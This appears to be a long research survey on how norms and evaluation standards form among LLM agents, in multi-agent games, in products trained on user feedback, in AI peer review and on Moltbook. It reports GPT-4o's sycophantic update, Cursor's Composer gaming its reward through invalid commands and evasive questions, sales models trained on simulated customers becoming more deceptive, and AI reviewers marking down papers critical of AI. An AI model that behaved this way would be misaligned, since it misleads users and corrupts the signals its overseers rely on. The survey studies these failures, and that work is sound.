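Cooperation grew across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. By the tenth generation, one Claude agent's strategy was to start by donating 62 per cent of its units and to give less to anyone who had donated under 24 per cent, which is a form of punishment. Cooperation did not grow in two of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents in those runs gave 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the three successful runs. The same rules led to different outcomes, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold for initial donations.

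Vallinder and Hughes then let donors give up units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters and ended up poorer. GPT-4o agents punished in 1.65 per cent, with little effect. Claude groups became richer on average, but they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, or about four times in some 7,200, so punishment itself can hardly explain the improvement. The threat of punishment might explain it, because the prompt warned every agent that others could punish it. The improvement might also be due to chance, since the runs varied a great deal.

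*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapts Axelrod's simulation for seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent takes a test worth about 50 points and can cheat to gain about 30 more. The program announces the scores and who cheated, and the agents take turns discussing the results. During the discussion, an agent can give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The prompt assigns each agent a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness, each out of seven.

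Groups with high levels of both traits punished most, but their ten runs differed widely. In two runs, nobody punished anyone. In two others, when an honest agent punished a cheat, another cheat retaliated on the punished cheat's behalf. In two runs where almost everyone cheated, agents who punished cheating were themselves punished because the others considered them a threat to order.

Horiguchi and colleagues regard this last pattern as a kind of metanorm that arose from discussion. It is nearly the reverse of Axelrod's metanorm, in which agents punished those who let cheating pass, and it is a small example of Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can protect almost any behaviour. A group of lenient AI judges might similarly mark down the one that grades strictly. But two runs are weak evidence, and the researchers had told these agents to be vengeful. Cheating was also always visible,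 so the runs could not reveal the weakness that Galan and Izquierdo found in Axelrod's norm, which collapsed once the remaining cheating was hard to see.

The design of Axelrod's model helped sustain its metanorm. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* points out that he tied an agent's readiness to punish non-punishers to its readiness to punish cheats. If the two can evolve separately, agents become less ready to punish non-punishers.

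Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated agents fishing in a shared lake. Each agent decides how hard to fish without knowing the formula that links effort to catch, and dies if its balance falls below zero. Agents can see how others are doing and pay to punish them. After each round, each agent proposes a community rule in a sentence or so, the group votes, and the program announces the winning rule to all.

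The researchers removed parts of this arrangement to see which mattered. Groups without the vote or any information about others' success lasted 16.2 rounds on average before the fish ran out or an agent starved. Groups that could learn from successful neighbours but had no common rule lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups with only the voted rule lasted 27.1. This fits Hadfield's argument that agents need an authoritative source, because each agent knew from the announcement what all the others had been told. However, the researchers created the institution themselves by writing the voting procedure and having a program run it.

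Gupta and colleagues also ran a removal test of the kind Anagnou and Salge ask for. They switched punishment off after 15 rounds, and cooperation quickly collapsed. But the agents in that test were simple programs with fixed rules for fishing, punishing and imitating, which the researchers used to check the simulator. In the experiments with language models, they removed the vote and the learning from others but left punishment in place. The test shows that punishment can sustain cooperation in this game, as theory already predicted, but does not show whether it does so among language models.

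### Did the experimenters supply the answer?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents in the naming game may just be repeating their training data. Social scientists have written about such games for decades, and models are trained on their papers. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the models recognised them. Most identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a choice that has just succeeded. The models were worse at predicting that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also consider the convergence trivial, because the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last word that matched.

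In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argue that the advice the models recite would not produce agreement across a group. Different pairs succeed with different letters at first, so the group would stay divided if each agent then stuck to its own letter. When they asked the models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, every answer was one opponent, so the models did not appear to recognise the group version of the game. They add that agents following a memorised script would not give in to a committed minority, and that nothing in the literature would lead Llama 3.1 to switch from Q to M.

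The reply is convincing about which letter wins, because no textbook contains that answer and it differs between models. It is less convincing about convergence itself, because agents would behave in roughly the same way whether they had read about coordination games, reasoned from the payoffs or copied their partners. A few lines of ordinary code would also behave this way. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that the problem can be serious in other games. In informal tests of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, most models' answers cited published research as the basis for their choices.

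Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model could have read about, though they doubt this is easy. Gupta and colleagues hid the link between actions and payoffs partly for the same reason. But a lake that everyone can overfish is a textbook example, so a model could recognise the story without knowing how actions determine payoffs.

The reply also does not address Anagnou and Salge's objection about loaded stakes. The prompt supplies the wish for points, the donor's wish for units and the fisher's fear of starving, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether language models would form conventions without being given such motives.

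Experiments on conformity come closer to that question, because a model may change its answer to match a group even when nobody offers it points. It may be treating the other answers as evidence, or acting as if it wanted the group's acceptance. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, found that models conformed more often when they were less certain of their own answers, as one would expect if they were treating the other answers as evidence. Bito and colleagues (2026) also set out to separate the two motives. One way to do so is to compare a public vote with a secret one, since both give the model the same evidence. Any extra conformity in public must have another cause, and a plausible one is that the model acts as if it wanted acceptance.

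If AI judges on a panel defer to one another because they are unsure, better evidence should make them more independent. If they defer to gain acceptance, hiding their verdicts from one another until all have voted may help more.

### How close these games come to evaluation

In the donor game, a donor has to judge a stranger's conduct, which is the closest any agent in these games comes to grading a piece of work. Vallinder and Hughes explain that the simplest standard counts every refusal to give as bad, so an agent that refuses to help a miser damages its own reputation. Agents that give to everyone then do just as well as agents that give selectively, which brings back the free-rider problem. In models where a reputation is either good or bad, theorists have found eight standards that keep cooperation stable, and under all eight a good agent can refuse to help a bad one without losing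 its good reputation. These standards are a kind of evaluation norm, but Vallinder and Hughes measured how much the agents gave and did not test which standard they used.

The other games leave out much of what makes evaluation difficult. Agents can see at once whether their letters match, and no letter is right or wrong, whereas people judging an essay may disagree about whether it is accurate. Saab and Abdallah also used some questions with right answers, taken from tests of school science and general knowledge. Changing which agents talked to each other changed how correct and incorrect answers spread through the group, but did not reliably make the group more accurate.

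## Deployed products that learn from their users

Experimenters set the points that agents played for in those games, but some commercial products are trained on their users' clicks and replies. Users know what they wanted from an answer, while the contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers often had to guess. But people click for many reasons, and the developer still decides which clicks count and how much.

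### From a reaction to a reward

A thumbs-up or an emoji applies to a single answer, so developers have no pair of answers to compare, but they can train a reward model to predict whether an answer will get that reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer.

1. They collected a million answers with the conversations that led up to them, and labelled each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't.
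2. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so they over-represented those answers until they made up a tenth of the data.
3. They trained a model to estimate the probability of a heart.
4. They used this estimate as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

The second step makes the estimates far too high. An answer with a true chance of 0.1 per cent gets an estimate of about 10 per cent. This does little harm, because the order of the answers shouldn't change and training depends only on differences between rewards.

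Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, and assigned users to them at random.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get one. The two versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Because the versions were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that the reward caused the change. The 28 per cent gain amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers, so reactions to a tiny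 share of answers changed how the chatbot spoke to everyone.

Continued use can become a reward in a similar way. Meta also lets people chat with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes and another to predict thumbs-ups, but decided that neither was safe to use as a direct reward. Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over questions. Thumbs-ups also cluster at the ends of conversations, where flattery is common. They are more frequent in some kinds of conversation than others, so a model can predict them from the topic without assessing the answer. Meta used the two predictions only to help pick training examples, and kept the preferences of trained annotators as its main reward.

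Users still influenced which versions Meta kept, because it compared each new version with the old one in a week-long trial. Seven of eight releases increased engagement. The exception was version 12. A reward model had scored its answers to users' messages higher in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65, but active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9 per cent. Users' behaviour had exposed a fault in a reward model built on paid annotators' preferences, though more engagement doesn't show that people were better off.

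### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

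A small calculation shows how this can happen even if the main reward stays exactly the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If thumbs have a weight of w and the main reward has the rest, the honest answer leads by

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 2 = 1 − 3w

The honest answer is 0.4 points ahead at a weight of 0.2 but 0.2 points behind at a weight of 0.4, so training at the higher weight would push the model towards flattery.

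OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds that people who tried this version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The team responsible for the model's tone had objected to the version and set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy.

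OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the previous version. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when user trials went well. It also planned to let volunteers test models early and to emphasise users' long-term satisfaction more.

Long-term satisfaction may not be a sufficient safeguard, given that the withdrawn version did well on a measure of whether users came back each day. The version OpenAI restored had problems too, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily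 users by the end of the year. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but the company still draws on users' reactions, and its *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5.3 Instant as directly reflecting user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow.

A case report like this can show that a failure happened and which checks missed it, but it is much weaker evidence of how much each cause contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and gave no comparison between versions trained with and without the thumbs reward. Thumbs were probably not the only user signal involved. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report, describes training GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Han and colleagues' experiment makes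 OpenAI's explanation more believable, because the researchers changed only the weight on users' reactions and the chatbot's manner changed with it.

### A code editor that retrains within hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, goes further and trains on users' actions almost continuously. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how accepted and rejected suggestions become a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

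0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Cursor could have set any other threshold t by giving a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection. The company thus decides how much interruption is tolerable, although users determine how often suggestions are accepted. Cursor's actual reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

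This method needs data from the current model, because users' reactions to an older model's suggestions don't show how they would respond to the new model's. Cursor therefore releases an updated model, collects users' reactions and trains again, in a cycle of one and a half to two hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so there is plenty of data.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they had previously accepted 30 of every 100, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that the accepted code was any better, since a programmer in a hurry could easily accept the faulty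 leap-year function.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, an agent that edits code on request. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after checking that it hasn't become worse on a set of tests. In a trial with users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. Survival is a stricter test of an edit than acceptance, because the programmer has had time to find mistakes.

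Composer also learned to avoid penalties. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

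Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. Their examples only partly support this, because both tricks kept users' displeasure from affecting the reward. Meta's chatbots came to ask too few questions and Composer too many, which suggests that the choice of which reactions to record mattered as much as what users wanted. Cursor also still relies heavily on invented tasks. *Composer 2.5*, its announcement of a later model, reports 25 times as many as for Composer 2.

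### Simulated customers, voters and readers

Developers can use purchases as a reward more directly by training a model on whichever sales pitch wins the customer. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this in a simulation where AI systems played the customers.

El and Zou had a small model, either Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.1 8B, read a real product description from Amazon and write competing pitches. Twenty simulated customers with different biographies, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read two pitches, gave their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou trained the small model on the majority's choice, and in a variant called text feedback they also trained it to predict the customers' thoughts. They repeated the experiment with election candidates seeking votes and with social media posts about news articles, using 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing in each case. They used GPT-4o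 to check the results for deception and other harmful content.

These are the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one minus 50 per cent, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | Deceptive outputs before | Deceptive outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
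| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check claims against the product description. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a detail the description didn't mention.

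The size of the effect varies widely. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, but misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by about three pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of the checks the rate was 2.54 per cent both before and after training. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in elections with increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric that come from Qwen. When El and Zou described the audience by age, education and income instead of using biographies, misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but election disinformation did not.

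El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models. They picked the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. But these participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. Real customers can discover that a case isn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented claims in this way.

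El and Zou point out that the simulation would be closer to reality in a market where AI agents do the buying. A seller trained in such a market would learn the buying model's standard, including whatever that model fails to check. But GPT-4o-mini never changed in response to the sellers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether buyers and sellers would develop a standard together.

### Users compared with paid raters

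Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. Their data give this some support. New users of Meta's chatbot whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. Users also react to things that nobody thought to test. ChatGPT's most vocal users complained almost immediately about GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's offline tests had missed.

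The argument against learning from users is that they reward what pleases them at the time, as participants did in the experiments on flattering advice. Han and colleagues' reward model for heart reactions was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Measuring whether people come back doesn't solve this problem, because they may come back for the flattery.

Both arguments seem right, but about different products. A programmer who keeps an edit may have run it and seen it work, whereas someone who takes advice about a relationship may not learn for months whether it was good. Whether a programmer keeps the code is therefore a better reward signal than a thumbs-up on personal advice. Developers can learn more from users' complaints than from either signal, but complaints are harder to use automatically. OpenAI could use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly in training, but its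 staff had to read the complaints about GPT-4o and decide what to do about them.

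## AI reviewers judging AI-written research

Academic conferences now use AI systems to judge papers that other AI systems helped to write. People also review most of these papers, and senior researchers decide which to accept, so AI reviewers' standards can be compared with human ones.

### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, was the first conference at which AI systems were both the main authors and the reviewers. Its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. They received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three models each scored all 253 from 1 to 6, using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers weighed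 both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

| Reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the expert's score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The models were given the same instructions, but Gemini's average score was almost two points higher than GPT-5's. They agreed somewhat more about which papers were stronger, with an average correlation of 0.48 between two models' scores (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Gemini's scores differed from the experts' by more than half the length of the scale. It called one paper "technically flawless", while the expert suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the good results. Because the organisers averaged the raw scores, a paper could be accepted with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the other models.

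The experts read only papers that the models had scored highly. This selection favours papers that the models overrated, so these differences probably exaggerate the general disagreement between models and experts. Nobody knows how many of the 174 papers that no expert read were good. The models' standard also came partly from people, because the organisers had adjusted the models' instructions until their scores followed human scores on older papers from ICLR, another machine-learning conference.

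### A shared taste for model-written text

Whole papers differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of prose on a model's choice. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) therefore used paired descriptions of the same item. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. The same five models then received each pair in both orders and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy.

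| Item | People choosing GPT-4's version | Models choosing GPT-4's version | People choosing GPT-3.5's version | Models choosing GPT-3.5's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues treat the rate at which people preferred the model's text as a rough upper limit on how much better that text really was, and they count any higher rate among models as bias. This reasoning works well for products, where people disliked the text that models chose. It is weaker for abstracts, because people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and the human figures come from only six research assistants per kind of item. Laurito and colleagues had called the result for abstracts inconclusive in their 2024 preprint.

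Self-preference does not seem to be the explanation. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the choices using

own-model premium = average rate of choosing one's own text − average rate of choosing another model's text

Every model judged every other, so differences in how well each one writes, or in how highly each one rates model-written text in general, cancel out. For products, the two rates were 78.8 and 77.5 per cent. Across all three kinds of item, the premium was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the data make a premium much above 4 points unlikely. Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the data are public.

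A shared taste matters more for peer review than self-preference would, because a conference couldn't avoid it by using one company's model to review papers written by another's. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, though, and newer ones may choose differently.

### Does the favour survive controls for quality?

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for the same bias in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and a third conference, ICML. They estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15 per cent. These are the average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10:

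| | Other reviews | AI-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to papers written with or without AI, but the increase appeared to be 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Adjusting for subject area made no difference. The papers also differed in quality, so Sharma and colleagues turned to 10,945 papers that had been reviewed both with and without AI assistance. Comparing reviews of the same paper reduced the gap to 0.10 points, which is weak evidence of favouritism (p = 0.058). When they also grouped papers by quality, as measured by a separate human review, they found no significant favouritism in any group.

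AI-assisted reviews appear to favour AI-assisted papers because they are lenient towards weak papers, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2 per cent of the lowest-rated group and 2.2 per cent of the highest. In an invented example, AI-assisted reviews add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to good ones, and 80 per cent of AI-assisted papers are weak compared with 40 per cent of the rest. AI-assisted papers then gain 0.4 points on average and the others 0.2. The 0.2-point difference looks like favouritism, even though the reviewers treated equally weak papers alike.

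So most of the apparent favour disappears, though a small amount could remain. Each quality group contained only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers, and a regression that compared different papers still found a favour of about half a point in the middle groups. People were also involved in these reviews. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write reviews by itself, it rated nearly everything between 6 and 7, whatever the paper's quality, which helps weak papers a great deal even if the model doesn't recognise who wrote them.

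These results don't contradict those of Laurito and colleagues, whose models had little except prose to judge. A reviewer of a full paper also sees its methods and results, and "AI-assisted" could mean that a model had rewritten only a sixth of the text.

### Rounds of writing and reviewing

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, October 2025) simulated a whole publishing process. The figures here come from a 2026 revision that used newer reviewing models. DeepSeek models wrote 100 papers on the same topics as 100 real ICLR submissions. A reviewing system then played the roles of three reviewers, the authors who replied to them, and a senior reviewer. It accepted papers with an average score of 6 or more. Models revised the rest in line with the reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds. In the first round, all three reviewing models favoured the machine-written papers.

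| Reviewing model | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The researchers gave 15 matched pairs of human and AI papers to annotators with graduate training in computer science, without telling them who wrote each paper. The annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7 per cent of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3 per cent. But these were the 15 pairs in which the models had favoured the AI paper most, so the annotators were almost certain to disagree with the models to some extent. The results don't show which papers people would have preferred across all 100 pairs.

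Real experiments would have been too expensive, so the writing system predicted their results, and the researchers capped the predicted improvements at those in the matching human paper. The reviewing models therefore accepted more than half of a set of papers whose findings were made up, which is more worrying than the scores. A reviewer that only reads a paper can't check its results against anything outside the paper. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate research and found no language-model system with an externally validated check inside its loop. Formal mathematics does better because a proof checker rejects an invalid proof, however well written it is.

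One revision also raised GPT-5.5's average score for rejected human papers from 4.99 to 5.29. Some of that was real improvement, since annotators found that revisions had dealt with 81 of 174 complaints that rewriting could address. But style also affected scores, as human papers' average rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when a model polished 40 per cent of their text while preserving the content.

A group of human-written papers that exposed failures, biases or security weaknesses in AI systems stayed near the bottom in every round, although ICLR had accepted several of them. Li and colleagues compared papers of this kind with papers on new methods that had received the same scores from human reviewers. The AI reviewers scored the critical papers 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Li and colleagues suspect that this results from training models to give positive responses, but they did not test it. Of all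 the differences in this simulation, this one looks most like a separate standard, because human reviewers had scored both kinds of paper equally.

### What conference participants thought of AI reviews

The best evidence in favour of AI reviewers comes from a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in stages, ran code to check calculations, searched for related work and criticised its own draft. It produced all the reviews in under a day, for less than a dollar per paper. It gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

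The organisers then asked authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate their agreement with statements about particular reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They received 5,834 responses, and AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table gives the largest differences in each direction.

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors | +0.67 |
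| Raised points not previously considered | +0.61 |
| Suggested better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggested better research design | +0.49 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |
| Contained technical errors of its own | +0.22 |

A preference survey can show whether people found reviews useful, which matters because authors are supposed to learn from them. It can also reveal weaknesses. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and importance poorly. But respondents who credit a review with finding an error may be wrong about the error, and the survey doesn't show whether the AI would have accepted the right papers. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) point out in *Review Arcade* that such studies can't establish whether AI and human reviewers reach the same judgements, and that AI reviews may look good partly because human reviews vary so much.

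The respondents were volunteers who knew which review was the AI's. Authors sent in only 575 responses about AI reviews, for nearly 23,000 papers, and they were more enthusiastic than committee members. Just 13.8 per cent of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the reviewing system on 783 errors that a model had planted in published papers. The system found 64 per cent of them, compared with 43 per cent for a model given a single prompt. A language model decided whether each review had caught the error, and no people took the test, so the result doesn't show that the system beats human reviewers. It does suggest that the praise for error-finding had some basis. AAAI asked only for error-finding, and an AI reviewer could well be good at that and poor at deciding which papers deserve to be published.

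### How a reviewer's taste could become the norm

AI reviewers could spread their preferences to authors and to later AI reviewers. Authors would learn what the reviewers rate highly and write accordingly, the accepted papers would become training text, and later reviewers trained on that text would rate the same things highly. Some of these steps have much better evidence than others.

| Link | Status |
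|---|---|
| AI reviewers reward model-like writing | Observed in experiments; small or absent in real reviews after controls |
| AI reviews affect which papers get in | Observed at Agents4Science; uncertain elsewhere |
| Authors write for AI reviewers | Shown to be possible; nobody has measured how common it is |
| Accepted papers pass the taste to later models | Conjecture |
| Reviewers trained on AI reviews become more alike | Observed in one experiment |
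| The whole loop strengthens itself | Conjecture |

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) use a detector's labels to estimate that AI systems generated 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. Scores from the AI reviews predicted acceptance less well than human scores did. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82 per cent of the time and the higher average AI score about 71 per cent of the time. However, most papers probably had more human scores than AI scores to average, which would favour the human figure.

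In a smaller sample, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Hatzel and colleagues found that human reviewers in that sample correlated with one another at only 0.14, so the AI reviewers agreed with humans about as much as humans agreed with each other. Because AI reviewers agree much more among themselves, an author who works out what one of them likes has probably learned something about the others, which isn't the case with human reviewers.

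Baumann and colleagues also found that having a model rewrite papers raised AI reviewers' scores and made the papers more alike. Hatzel and colleagues tested this on 984 papers, allowing only surface edits guided by an AI review. After ten rounds, 36 per cent of scores had risen and 22 per cent had fallen. When unedited papers were reviewed again, 27 per cent of scores rose and 28 per cent fell, so the edits had a real but modest effect. With instructions closer to those of Baumann and colleagues, the effect was not statistically significant. *APRES* (2026) describes a tool for raising review scores that revises papers towards a rubric it has discovered. But authors also use models to improve their English, and readers can't tell the motive from a paper's text.

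Selection by reviewers may have less effect than authors' own habits. If half of all submissions were machine-written, such papers would make up between 54 and 60 per cent of those accepted at the acceptance rates in *LLM-REVal*. ICLR also publishes its rejected papers, so a model trained on everything from the conference would learn from those too.

The link from old reviews to new reviewers is better supported. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, trained a small Llama model on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review the 2024 papers. They then trained successor models on different mixtures of its reviews and ICLR's official reviews, and tested them all on the same 2,000 papers.

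| Measure | Trained on official reviews only | Trained on generated reviews only |
|---|---|---|
| Papers rated 3 | 20.1% | 11.2% |
| Papers rated 6 | 33.4% | 40.0% |
| Average distance between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.142 |

The successors trained on generated reviews gave fewer harsh ratings, and their reviews of any one paper were about 11 per cent more alike. Much of the change in ratings appeared when only a third of the training reviews were generated. A second round of training that again included generated reviews made the models' reviews still more uniform. After a second round with only official reviews, models with and without earlier exposure to generated reviews wrote about equally varied reviews, so training on human reviews may be able to undo the damage. These results come from one small model trained on reviews, and Ho and colleagues did not test whether the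 model reviewers came to prefer machine-written papers.

Even a complete loop might not be an evaluation norm in Anagnou and Salge's sense. Authors have a stake in being accepted, but an AI reviewer at Agents4Science lost nothing by disagreeing with the other two. The loop would be more like the trading firms' race for speed, with authors competing under a scoring rule that the organisers could change. For now, people also impose the punishments. In 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers after finding that reviewers had used AI despite agreeing not to.

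Researchers could test the conjectured link directly by training one AI reviewer on papers that AI reviewers had accepted and another on papers that people had accepted from the same pool. Both would then score matched human-written and machine-written versions of new papers. If the first reviewer favoured the machine-written versions more than the second did, and the gap widened when researchers trained a successor on the papers the first had chosen, the preference for machine writing would be passing from one reviewer to the next through the papers.

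## Votes and sanctions on a social network of AI agents

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, every agent has a public score that other agents can raise or lower. An agent there can lose reputation when others disagree with it, unlike an AI reviewer at a conference. This makes Moltbook a sensible place to check whether deployed agents enforce standards on one another.

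### How an agent comes to vote

Moltbook copies the design of Reddit. Agents post in communities on particular topics, comment on posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. Votes add up to an agent's karma, and the feed can rank posts by score, so votes also affect what other agents see. People may watch but not take part.

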